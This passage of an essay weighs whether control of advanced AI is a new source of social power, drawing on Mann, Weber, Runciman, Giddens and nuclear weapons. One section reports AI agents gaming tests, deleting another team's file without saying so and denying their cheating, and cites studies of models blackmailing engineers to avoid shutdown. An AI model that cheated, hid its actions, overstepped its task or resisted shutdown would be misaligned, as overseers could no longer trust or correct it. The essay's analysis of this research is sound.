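| Capital | Labor's share (elasticity 2) | Labor's share (elasticity 0.5) | Output lost in a general strike (elasticity 2) | Output lost in a general strike (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 94% | 54% | 100% |
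| 100 | 13% | 99% | 24% | 100% |

So the same building boom could make workers nearly irrelevant or leave them with almost all the income. In the second case, people would still have to do some tasks that machines could not, and machines would be so plentiful that an extra one would be worth very little. The owners' total income would fall from 0.4 to about 0.01, so they would stop building long before capital had grown a hundredfold. The companies spending $828 billion this year are in effect betting on a high elasticity, at least for the work their customers want done.

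The elasticity could also change as AI improves. Agents that fail unpredictably still need people to check them, which keeps the elasticity down. If agents become reliable, it will rise, and workers who were bottlenecks could become easy to replace within a year.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. With an elasticity of 2, output grows from 1 to about 21, and workers' total pay rises from 0.6 to about 2.8, more than four times as much. This assumes that wages stay equal to what labor adds to output, which is doubtful if a few owners set the terms. But even with higher pay, workers would be much easier to do without, so the strike figures are more relevant to power than the income shares. They support the earlier argument that replacing workers takes away their leverage, and they show that this leverage could shrink well before AI had replaced everyone.

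But that shift of power takes place within the economy, from people who sell their work to people who own capital, so it is not by itself an argument for a fifth source. The formula gives the same result whether one company owns all the data centers or a million pension savers each own a share. It also gives the same result if K stands for ordinary robots, and it leaves out anyone's ability to refuse a customer or set a model's goals.

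### The dispute over technofeudalism

Some writers think that the owners of digital infrastructure have already moved beyond ordinary economic power. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argued in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that they have replaced capitalism with something closer to feudalism. In his view, a capitalist profits by selling goods in a market, whereas Amazon owns the place where others sell, decides which products a shopper sees, and charges the sellers for access. He calls this charge "cloud rent" and compares the sellers to vassals. He compares users to serfs because their unpaid posts and reviews make the platform more valuable.

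The critic Evgeny Morozov had attacked earlier versions of this idea, including Varoufakis's, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). Morozov argued that companies such as Google are recognizably capitalist because they compete, produce something and invest heavily in research and equipment. In his view, people who call monopoly, state favors or the taking of other people's data feudal are idealizing capitalism, which has always included such things.

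The spending on data centers fits Morozov's account better, because companies have to borrow billions every few years to replace equipment, and a feudal lord did not have to replace his land. Still, heavy investment doesn't rule out rent, since a landlord may also spend a lot on a building. Varoufakis has a point about the cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay them, whichever wins more customers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer other companies' models through their own services.

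Whether cloud companies earn rent or profit matters little for Mann's list of sources of power, because both are economic power. These companies also lack the courts and soldiers that turned great feudal manors into small states.

### What owners of compute can do that other owners cannot

Landlords, banks and electricity companies can all refuse a customer or cut one off. But in many countries the law requires an electricity company to serve anyone in its area who pays, while a cloud company can usually choose its customers. Compute owners therefore have more freedom to refuse customers than electricity companies do, though a legislature could end that freedom by treating them as utilities.

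A staffing agency is a better comparison. If an agency withdraws its temporary workers after a dispute, the client can try to hire them directly, and some may prefer to stay. A company that runs its own closed model on its own machines can withdraw thousands of AI agents at once. The customer cannot hire them away, and they have no contracts or friendships that would delay their departure. The company can also reassign them to its own projects the same day and, when capacity is short, decide whose work gets done first. Owners of farmland, factories or office buildings have never had this combination of powers over skilled labor.

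These powers all require a model as well as the machines. An owner that rents out its data center gives up most of them while the lease lasts. Amazon can turn off computers that Anthropic uses, but owning them does not let Amazon retrain Claude or give it new goals.

Turning off the data centers would also be expensive for their owners. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and few other customers could replace a tenant of that size. The Bank of England estimates the large technology firms' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Owners with obligations on that scale need their tenants' payments nearly as much as the tenants need their data centers.

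Google is in the strongest position, because it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else and trains some of the best models. It would lose less by cutting off Anthropic than Amazon would. But if it did so to win customers for Gemini, it would be using its property against a competitor, as railroad and oil companies did before it.

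## Whether AI systems are holders of power rather than a source of it

Google, Anthropic and the Commerce Department all hold some power over AI. Some writers think certain AI systems now count as powerful organizations too.

Whether AI systems hold power is a separate question from whether control of them is a source of power in Mann's sense. A source is a way of organizing people, such as an army, and a holder is whoever uses it, such as the general in command. Military power remains a source when one general replaces another. One holder can also draw on several sources, as medieval bishops did when they preached, collected rents and advised kings.

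AI could hold power without being a source of it. If an AI system ran a trading company by itself, it would hold economic power, and Mann would not need a fifth category to describe that. Control of AI could also be a fifth source even if no AI system held any power. The two claims are in tension, because controllers lose control of an AI system to the extent that it exercises power on its own account.

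### The argument that AI is a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI. (The gorilla is the proverbial one that sits wherever it wants.) Each actor can use the five kinds of power on the article's list:

- economic power, over resources and incentives;
- epistemic power, over what counts as fact;
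- narrative power, over how people interpret the facts;
- authoritative power, which rests on consent;
- physical power, which includes force and the threat of it.

At present, AI mostly has power over facts and their interpretation, but the article argues that it could use all five.

The article begins by criticizing lawmakers for repeatedly fitting AI into existing categories. The European Union's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law. Other rules treat AI as a platform like social media or as critical infrastructure like a nuclear plant. The article argues that this "analogy trap" leads to overlapping and contradictory rules, and that none of these categories accounts for how some AI systems make decisions that everyone else has to adapt to.

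Under its test, an entity is an actor if others must arrange their behavior around what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Companies are the precedent. Courts began to treat them as actors because people were already bargaining with them and suing them, and nobody had to believe that a company had a mind. The claim about AI likewise depends on function, not on consciousness or legal personhood. The test covers only some AI systems and excludes markets, which influence everyone but make no decisions that anyone could trace to them.

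The best example in the article is a fraud detection system that freezes a bank account. Suppose a customer tries to pay for a hotel abroad, and the system classifies the payment as fraud and blocks the account without any employee looking at the case. The customer has to phone the bank, prove who they are and wait, and the person who answers may not know what triggered the block. In hiring, a manager may still choose from the candidates the software recommends, but the fraud detection system blocks the account itself.

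### Why delegation does not create a new holder of power

But the bank chose the system, decided how much risk to accept and can unfreeze the account. It can block the payment only because it has the customer's money and a contract that allows it. Similarly, a legislature that sets up a tax office gives the staff considerable discretion, but it can change their rules or abolish the office. The office exercises political power throughout. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) states the general principle that if the people who design or deploy a system have effective control of it, they are the ones with power.

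The cases in *The Digital Gorilla* mostly support this reply. When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned to downgrade résumés containing the word "women's". Both systems fail the third part of the article's test because their owners overrode them completely.

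A British system for detecting benefit fraud is a harder case. According to the article, it wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the results because staff relied on them too, and the department paused only parts of the system. But the department could still override the system, even though claimants could not. Likewise, drivers have to obey a red traffic light that the city can reprogram. The test is therefore too easy to pass if it considers only the people subject to a system.

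The article concedes that all of AI's legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. This concession is serious because Mann's sources have some independence from each other, whereas the grading algorithm lost all its authority when the government stopped using it.

Lazar does not think the reply works for every system. In his account, a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise and is not under someone else's effective control. A program that applies preset rules is only a tool, but a system may exercise power itself if it has learned its own behavior and works too fast and too widely for its designers or users to control. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples.

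It seems premature to conclude that chatbots hold power themselves, because their developers can retrain or withdraw them. However, developers do not choose each answer a chatbot gives. "Effective control" covers both stopping a system and getting it to do what one wants, and developers are much better at stopping it.

### How often models do something other than what they are told

Controlling AI systems gives people power only as far as the systems follow their instructions, just as a general whose troops ignore one order in ten is weaker than a general with an equally large army that obeys every order.

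Cheating rates give a rough measure of how well AI agents follow instructions. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets credit for a task through a shortcut that its user did not want. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

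Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, an organization that gave agents a million such tasks would still get about 8,000 cheats. Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent for the others. A controller therefore can't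 assume that a million copies will fail independently of one another, as human clerks might.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Controllers also may not find out that a model has cheated. When the British government's AI Security Institute asked models afterward about their cheating, most would not admit it, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

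These are mostly tests, and many of the shortcuts are trivial, but some are not. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for the answers to a security test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

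### Whether training carries over to new situations

Developers try to prevent such behavior through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as they intend. This training cannot cover every situation, so its success depends heavily on how well it carries over to unfamiliar ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic that placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

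A more efficient remedy was to train a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best results from training on dilemmas like those in the test, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, even though advising a user is quite different from acting alone.

Training a model on dilemmas that resembled the test mostly improved its test score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is risky because it makes misbehavior harder for developers to detect without removing much of it. A developer could believe it controlled a model that had only learned how to behave in one kind of test.

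The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Supervision is also getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more.

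The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers already understand well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents had public benchmarks for each failure, and a developer has no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

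The fifth-source thesis needs a developer's models to stay loyal to the developer inside other organizations, even in places the developer has never seen and among customers who might be trying to remove that loyalty. This is a problem for the thesis because training is least dependable in those conditions. The power to cut off a customer is much more secure because it doesn't depend on the model's loyalty, but it is only economic power.

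### Rulers whose servants had their own interests

Rulers have always depended on people with interests of their own. In Mann's account, agrarian rulers lost land and offices to the lieutenants and officials who were supposed to manage them. The Mamluks of medieval Egypt may be the closest historical parallel to alignment training. Sultans bought boys from distant peoples and raised them as slave soldiers, far from their families, so that they would be loyal only to their master. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a large force of them. After he died in 1249, his son Turanshah favored his own followers over his father's soldiers. The Mamluks killed Turanshah in 1250, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

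Their loyalty to the father had not carried over to the son. But the takeover changed only who held power. The new sultans commanded soldiers and governed a territory as the old ones had, so Mann would need no new source to describe their power. The same would probably be true if AI systems seized an army or a government. Even a complete loss of human control would not by itself show that there is a fifth source of power.

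The comparison with the Mamluks fails because the aims differ. The Mamluks had commanders and a common interest in keeping their position, whereas an agent that cheats is usually trying to finish its task. Vaid's agents copied each other's shortcuts, much as everyone in an office might pad their expenses. Padded expenses cost the employer money but don't put the staff in charge. Likewise, a developer can lose some control of its models without the models gaining power.

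### Which reading fits which degree of control

AI is a tool when the organization using it can reliably direct it and replace it. The bank's fraud detector and the algorithm that valued houses in Dakar both fit this description.

Control of AI could be a separate source of power only if the developer had equally reliable control of models at work in other organizations. No current evidence shows that any developer has that much control.

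AI systems would be actors in their own right if nobody could reliably direct or stop them and they pursued consistent aims. Both conditions are necessary. A car with faulty brakes, for example, is out of control but has no aims, so it doesn't hold power over anyone.

The leading models of late 2026 are closest to tools, though unreliable ones. Their developers can still withdraw them, and the best of them rarely cheat in tests, but nobody can be sure how they will act in unfamiliar situations. Better training methods would make AI systems less likely to become actors, but would not necessarily strengthen the fifth-source thesis, because customers that run their own copies of a model could use the same methods.

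## Where AI falls in Weber's, Runciman's and Giddens's classifications

Mann classifies organized networks of people, so control of AI can be a fifth source in his scheme only if it organizes people in a new way. Max Weber classified the groups that compete for power in a community. W. G. Runciman classified the ways people get others to act, and Anthony Giddens classified both resources and institutions. A technology that needs a new category in one of these schemes may fit an existing category in another.

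### Weber's classes, status groups and parties

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. On this definition, AI is one more basis for power. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, points out that the definition makes power a matter of degree. A developer that would get its way with a customer nine times out of ten has more power than one that would do so once in ten, and a good rival model would reduce both developers' power.

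Weber never listed the bases of power, because he considered the concept "sociologically amorphous". Anter thinks this was a mistake and that Weber could have drawn up a typology. Weber did classify the groups among which a community divides its power. Members of a class have similar chances in life because they have similar property or skills to sell. Members of a status group share a degree of social honor and a way of life. Members of a party organize to influence what a larger group does, and a party can exist in a club as well as in a state.

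In Weber's scheme, control of AI mostly belongs under class. Weber lists transferable monopolies among the kinds of property that distinguish owners from one another, and the weights of an unmatched model are a good example. People whose skills a model can copy have less to sell. AI may also weaken some status groups, since Weber expected technological upheaval to threaten status and make class more important. Lawyers owe part of their standing to long training and certificates, which would count for less if clients could get equally good advice from a model. An AI company that campaigns against a law acts as a party, or at least as a party's donor, as English breweries did in Weber's time.

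This scheme doesn't need a new category for AI, because even if AI changes who gets the most income, honor and influence, people would still be competing for them.

### Domination through interests and through authority

Weber also distinguished domination through a constellation of interests, which is typical of economic life, from domination through authority. Akademie Aktuell (2005), the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, calls the two types fundamentally different.

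Anter retells Weber's example of a large bank that has a monopoly on credit. The bank can dictate the terms of a loan, and a company accepts them because it needs the money, but the bank does not yet give the company orders. If the bank's directors then join the company's supervisory board, the bank can command the company's executives through the board.

AI developers are mostly in the position of Weber's bank before it has any seats on the board. Their customers accept the price and the rules of use because they want the model. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was an exercise of authority, since Anthropic complied with it despite calling it disproportionate.

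A developer would gain something like the bank's seats if its models stayed loyal to it while working inside a ministry. The fifth-source thesis depends on this case, which fits neither of Weber's types of domination well. Authority requires some willingness to obey, usually because people believe that law, tradition or an extraordinary leader justifies the command. The ministry's staff would never have agreed to obey the developer and might not know that it was giving orders. The developer wouldn't be relying on the ministry's interests either. Weber's general definition of power still covers the case.

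Some writers would not accept Weber's division. LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, an essay about Amazon, takes up the legal scholar Robert Lee Hale's view that anyone who can give orders and penalize people for disobeying them is a government. By that standard, the bank governs its borrowers before it has a seat on any board, and an AI company that suspends accounts governs its users. Control of AI would then be political power, and a fifth category would be even less necessary. But Hale's definition does not account for how easily people can leave, so it would also count any shopkeeper who bans rude customers as a government.

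### Bureaucracy as the closest classical parallel

Weber's account of bureaucracy comes closer to describing AI than anything else in classical sociology. He called bureaucracy a "precision instrument" that can serve political, economic or any other interests in domination. Its officials handle specialized tasks according to general rules, and because they are loyal to the office rather than to a person, the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and when he retired he was surprised to see them carry on without him.

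Model weights are even easier to transfer. A thief with a stolen copy and enough compute could use the model without having to win over any officials.

Weber also warned against confusing indispensability with power. Slaves were indispensable wherever free people despised work, yet they did not rule. So hospitals' and ministries' dependence on AI would not by itself make its suppliers powerful. But officials, unlike most slaves, have expert knowledge. Weber compared a political leader facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts, and he observed that officials protect their advantage through secrecy, as the Persian shah's treasury officials did by using a secret script. AI developers have a similar advantage over governments, because they know what an unreleased model can do before anyone else does. Such knowledge is one way the people who control an instrument can gain power of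 their own. Weber left open whether bureaucracy was becoming more powerful everywhere, since parliaments and outside experts could resist it.

AI resembles a bureaucracy less when a government rents it than when the government runs it on its own computers. Officials have good reason to keep working for a conqueror who takes the capital, because their livelihoods depend on it. But if the ministries rent their models from a foreign company, a conqueror or a newly elected government gets those models only if the company agrees. Rented AI is more like mercenaries, who can decline to renew their contract.

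### Runciman's three ways of moving people

Runciman, a British sociologist, recognized only three kinds of power in the second volume of *A Treatise on Social Theory* (1989). They rest on control of the means of production, persuasion and coercion. Each works through its own inducements and sanctions. An employer can pay or dismiss people, a priest can give or withhold approval, and an officer can protect or hurt people.

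This is the hardest scheme in which to count AI as a new kind of power, because it classifies power by people's reasons for complying, whatever organizations or machines are involved. A police force and a guerrilla army both belong under coercion, however differently they operate. A fourth kind of power would have to give people a reason to comply other than material gain, belief or approval, and fear of harm. AI offers four candidates for such a reason, but none quite qualifies.

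Dependence is the most obvious source of an AI supplier's power. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may do whatever the supplier asks, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw a useful service, which is an economic sanction.

Removing options looks more promising, because it involves no inducement or sanction. Lazar counts it among the ways AI and related software shape what people do. In Meta's virtual world Horizons, for example, software keeps a four-foot boundary around each avatar, so one user cannot grope another's avatar, and nobody has to persuade or threaten anyone to prevent it.

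However, people removed one another's options long before there were computers. *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey 2007) distinguishes threatening someone until they leave an area, which controls their behavior, from having them seized and carried out, which controls only their situation. Brey also cites an older list of five forms of power, by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz, that separates force from coercion and also includes manipulation, authority and influence. If Runciman's scheme has a gap here, it predates AI, because prison cells and city walls also remove options. Software does make the removal of options much more precise, since it can block one person but not their neighbor, and its rules can change overnight. But a user whom one model refuses can try another. If there is no comparable model, the developer's power comes from its monopoly, which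 is a form of economic power.

Manipulation is a candidate because an AI system could learn what sways each individual. The political theorist Steven Lukes, in a 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, discusses the related practice of nudging, or arranging choices so that people tend to pick one option while the others remain open. Critics object that nudging exploits people's biases without their noticing. Including influence that people don't notice stretches Runciman's category of persuasion a little, but advertising and ritual already did that.

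The last candidate is the replacement of people, on which the best case for a fifth source rests. It fails because an employer who replaces typists with a model has not moved the typists to do anything. In Runciman's terms, the change appears only as a loss of power for the typists, whose threat to strike no longer works. This is a weakness of the scheme, since it would barely register what could be AI's largest effect on power, but it is not evidence of a fourth way to move people.

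### Giddens's resources and institutions

In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens divided resources into allocative resources, which give command over things such as land, machines and goods, and authoritative resources, which give command over people, including their time and movements.

AI falls on both sides of this division. A model that steers robots around a warehouse is an allocative resource. If the same model assigns shifts to the human staff, it is also an authoritative one. Lazar notes that employers can already use language software to check their employees' messages for forbidden behavior.

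A medieval estate gave its lord both land and the people who worked it, so AI is not unusual in combining control of things with control of people. It is more unusual in moving work from people to things. If models take over the work of two hundred clerks, the clerks' manager goes from commanding people to commanding machines that produce much the same results.

That matters because Giddens thought subordinates always have some means of influencing their superiors, which he called the dialectic of control. Clerks can work slowly, leak documents or resign. A model may fail or cheat, but it does not slow down to bargain for higher pay. Giddens's division therefore describes the worry behind the fifth-source thesis better than Mann's list does, without needing an extra category.

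Giddens also divided the institutions of modern societies into four clusters, in *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), and *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990):

- capitalism, which is production for competitive markets by owners of capital who hire wage labor;
- industrialism, which is the use of machinery and inanimate energy in production;
- surveillance, which is the control of information and the supervision of people;
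- military power, which is control of the means of violence.

Mann would treat capitalism and industrialism as parts of economic power. Giddens separated them because a society can have one without the other. The Soviet Union built steelworks and power stations without private capitalists, with many of the same effects on workers and the landscape as in the West.

Giddens's scheme already has a separate place for technology, under industrialism. AI belongs partly there, as machinery for mental work, and partly under surveillance, because it can review citywide camera footage that a government once needed a great many people to watch. But this gives little support for listing control of advanced AI separately. Industrialism covers steam engines, assembly lines and power grids alike, and it doesn't address who can refuse a customer or set a model's goals.

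### The classifications compared

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where control of AI goes | Is a new category needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's class, status and party | Groups that compete for a community's power | Mostly class | No |
| Weber's types of domination | Grounds on which people comply | Interests, as with the monopoly bank | Only if developers can command their models inside other organizations |
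| Runciman's three kinds of power | Inducements and sanctions | Mostly production, with some persuasion | No |
| Giddens's resources | Command over things and over people | Both | No |
| Giddens's institutions | The main institutions of modern societies | Mainly industrialism and surveillance | No, because technology already has a place |
| Mann's four sources | Organized networks of people | Economic power, or political power where a state directs the AI | Only if control of AI organizes people in a new way |

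Weber's types of domination and Mann's sources of social power could both need a new category if a developer directs its models' work inside organizations it does not run. If that never happens, none of these classifications has to change.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

Part of the dispute over whether control of advanced AI is a fifth source of social power is about terminology. Anter complains that social scientists still confuse power with rule, and adds that Weber did so too in his early drafts. If two people agree about everything a developer can do and everything that will follow from it, but still argue over whether to call its position a "source" of power, they are arguing about a label.

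Lukes is more tolerant of such arguments. In his Circus Bazaar preface he calls power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that its users will never stop disputing its proper use, and he thinks the dispute can produce insights that neither side would gain by winning it. That may be true, but it gives no reason to prefer one classification to another. A good reason would be that a classification leads people to expect something its rivals do not, and several of the differences between these schemes do lead to different expectations.

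Weber's distinction between domination through interests and domination through authority suggests how people would respond when a comparable model comes onto the market. Customers who accepted a developer's terms out of interest would renegotiate or leave, while people who obey an authority would mostly go on obeying, since they were not comparing offers.

Weber thought that France had coups instead of true revolutions partly because every new ruler could take over the same bureaucracy. If AI is a similar instrument, whoever wins an election or seizes the capital will be able to use it. If control of AI is a separate source of power, new rulers will have to bargain with the people who control it.

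Runciman's scheme implies that a developer will eventually give in to a government that has more money, more public support and the police on its side. The scheme could not easily explain a developer that held out against such a government for many years.

Giddens's separation of industrialism from capitalism matters most to the question of public ownership. If AI developers' power comes from capitalism, nationalizing them should remove much of it. If AI's effects on work come from the machinery itself, as the word "industrialism" suggests, a state-owned laboratory would produce many of the same effects. Clerks, for example, would still lose their leverage, but to a ministry instead of a company.

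Giddens also expected each cluster to provoke its own opposition. Labor movements resist capitalism, environmental movements resist industrialism, campaigns for free speech and democracy resist surveillance, and peace movements resist military power. If AI only strengthens these four clusters, its opponents should mostly be trade unionists, people living near data centers, civil libertarians and campaigners against autonomous weapons, each group with its own demands. A lasting movement that cared mainly about who controls the most capable models would be harder to fit into Giddens's scheme.

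## Nuclear weapons as a test of the classification

A lasting movement did form around control of nuclear weapons. Mann took part in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and he told Adereth that this persuaded him to treat military power as a separate source. Nuclear weapons are therefore part of the reason his list has four sources. But he never listed them as a source of their own, even though they let a government destroy a distant country within an hour.

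Nuclear weapons are a useful check on the five tests for a separate source of power. Mann's theory does not count them as a separate source, so if they passed, the tests would be looser than his theory. If they fail, the reasons may also apply to AI.

### How Mann treats nuclear weapons

The fourth volume of *The Sources of Social Power* covers 1945 to 2011. Mann names nuclear weapons as one of the period's three great crises, along with the recession of 2008 and climate change. In *Global crisis* (2013), a chapter of that volume, he argues that globalization mostly spread familiar social structures over a larger area. He makes a major exception for the peace that came to most of the world after 1945. This peace had several causes, but he thinks the main one was that nuclear weapons made war between the greatest powers completely irrational.

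Mann describes this as a change within military power. He writes that military power spread to the limits of the earth and then came back at its users like a "lethal boomerang". Governments took evasive action, and "the military backbone of most states has turned to jelly". Mann (2013), in *Conclusion*, adds that nuclear weapons and the easing of the Cold War brought a decline in "usable military power". A government with a thousand warheads can destroy far more than any government could in 1940, but it can do less with that capacity.

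In *On Wars* (2023), Mann concludes that small groups of rulers and advisers have almost always decided on war, in democracies as well as dictatorships. His extreme case is the American president's power to launch missiles that could destroy the world, and he notes that Putin and Xi could do the same. Mann's *Explaining the Irrationality of War* uses the same example and still lists armed force as one of only four ways to get what one wants.

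The best argument for a fifth source is that AI lets leaders act without the people they used to need. Nuclear weapons already did some of this. Conquering a country takes hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who may desert or refuse to fire, while a few missile crews can destroy it. Mann did not consider nuclear weapons a new source of power, so needing fewer people is not enough to make something one, at least when the people no longer needed all did the same kind of work.

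### Who controls the bomb

The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The president appointed the commission's five members, and it took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947. The commission owned all the fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The act also made information about making or using nuclear weapons secret as soon as it was created, even if no official had classified it.

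For several years the commission also kept the finished bombs. The armed forces asked for custody in 1948, and President Truman refused. The military held most of the weapons by the end of the 1950s, but civilian agencies still design and build the warheads.

The bomb therefore had an organization outside the armed forces, with its own staff, property and secrets. The commission was still part of the state, though, so it does not seem to pass the test of separate organization. Congress paid for it, and the president decided how many weapons it would make. Central banks and space agencies are also parts of the state with their own staff and buildings. When Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its work to other agencies, no independent network of people lost power.

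The political theorist Langdon Winner had a better argument that the bomb organizes people in its own way. Brey (2005) reports in *Artifacts as Social Agents* that Winner believed most technologies can fit several kinds of society, but that the bomb is so lethal that its owners need a rigid, centralized chain of command, closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable. "The internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian", Winner wrote. If he is right, even the most democratic country that has the bomb must contain an authoritarian network to control it.

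Brey replies that the bomb's physical properties do not produce this arrangement directly. People set up a strict chain of command because they believe the bomb is lethal and that someone might steal it, and everyone else accepts the arrangement because they believe the same. Nuclear states control their weapons differently, which gives Brey some support. American weapons have coded locks, but the crew of a British missile submarine can launch without a code from London because the Royal Navy relies on its officers' discipline.

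But both countries do have a strict chain of command, so Winner seems roughly right about the outcome. His argument still does not make the bomb a separate source of power, because armies had such chains of command long before 1945, and the bomb requires a stricter version of them.

Armies could always strike farther than they could govern, and nuclear weapons made that gap as wide as it can get. An intercontinental missile can destroy a target on another continent in about half an hour, but it can't collect taxes, guard a road or keep a friendly government in office there.

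### Why only governments have had the bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. The American government could afford this because it already had taxpayers, an army and a large industrial economy. Private companies did much of the work without gaining control of the result. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium factory at Hanford for reimbursement of its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

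Other governments followed slowly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had one by the late 1960s, though it has never said so. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. By 2006, 61 years after the first bomb, nine states had nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) still counted nine.

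No private holder of nuclear weapons has emerged. Cato Unbound's *Some Final Responses* (2011) points out that no terrorist group had obtained one, despite repeated dire warnings. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and an interest in Australian uranium, but it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with nerve gas, which was much easier to make.

Nuclear weapons fail the test of independence because political leaders could take them away from the people who controlled them. The American army built the bomb, but Congress transferred it to a civilian commission by an ordinary act. In South Africa, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the program closed, and the people who ran it obeyed. Scientists were no better able to resist. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, but he could not stop the commission from taking away his security clearance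 in 1954. His case fits Mann's low estimate of scientists' power.

Nuclear weapons also give a reason not to rely on scarcity as evidence of a separate source of power. Only a very small number of states have had them for about eighty years, far longer than any AI developer has kept a lead, and those states have still not become a separate kind of power holder.

### What nuclear weapons can obtain

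A government might convert nuclear weapons into other kinds of power by, for example, threatening a neighbor into handing over territory or changing its policies. Political scientists call this compellence and distinguish it from deterrence, which uses threats to prevent an action.

Two statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons help in such confrontations appeared in the same journal issue in January 2013, and they seem to contradict each other. The Washington think tank CNAS (2014) counted them among the most widely discussed in the field.

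Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, one state demanded something of another and threatened force. A review of their later book, the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, gives the results for 210 threats:

| Who made the threat | Success rate | Success rate of states without nuclear weapons |
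|---|---|---|
| All nuclear states | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening a state that had no nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies about fifty threats. They would have succeeded about sixteen times at the other states' rate. A difference of about six cases is better evidence that nuclear weapons did not help threats succeed than that they made threats less likely to succeed.

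Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquest, and that using them to punish someone would also badly damage the attacker's own interests. A government might accept that damage if its own survival were at stake, so deterrence can work. A government that merely wants a piece of land or a change of policy probably wouldn't, and its target knows this. After Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, it refused to leave even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain had to send a fleet.

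The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads got its way a little over half the time, and the state with fewer did so about one time in six. Kroenig thinks the stronger side can take more risks because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. He wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the result held in simple comparisons, in regressions and in a wide variety of checks.

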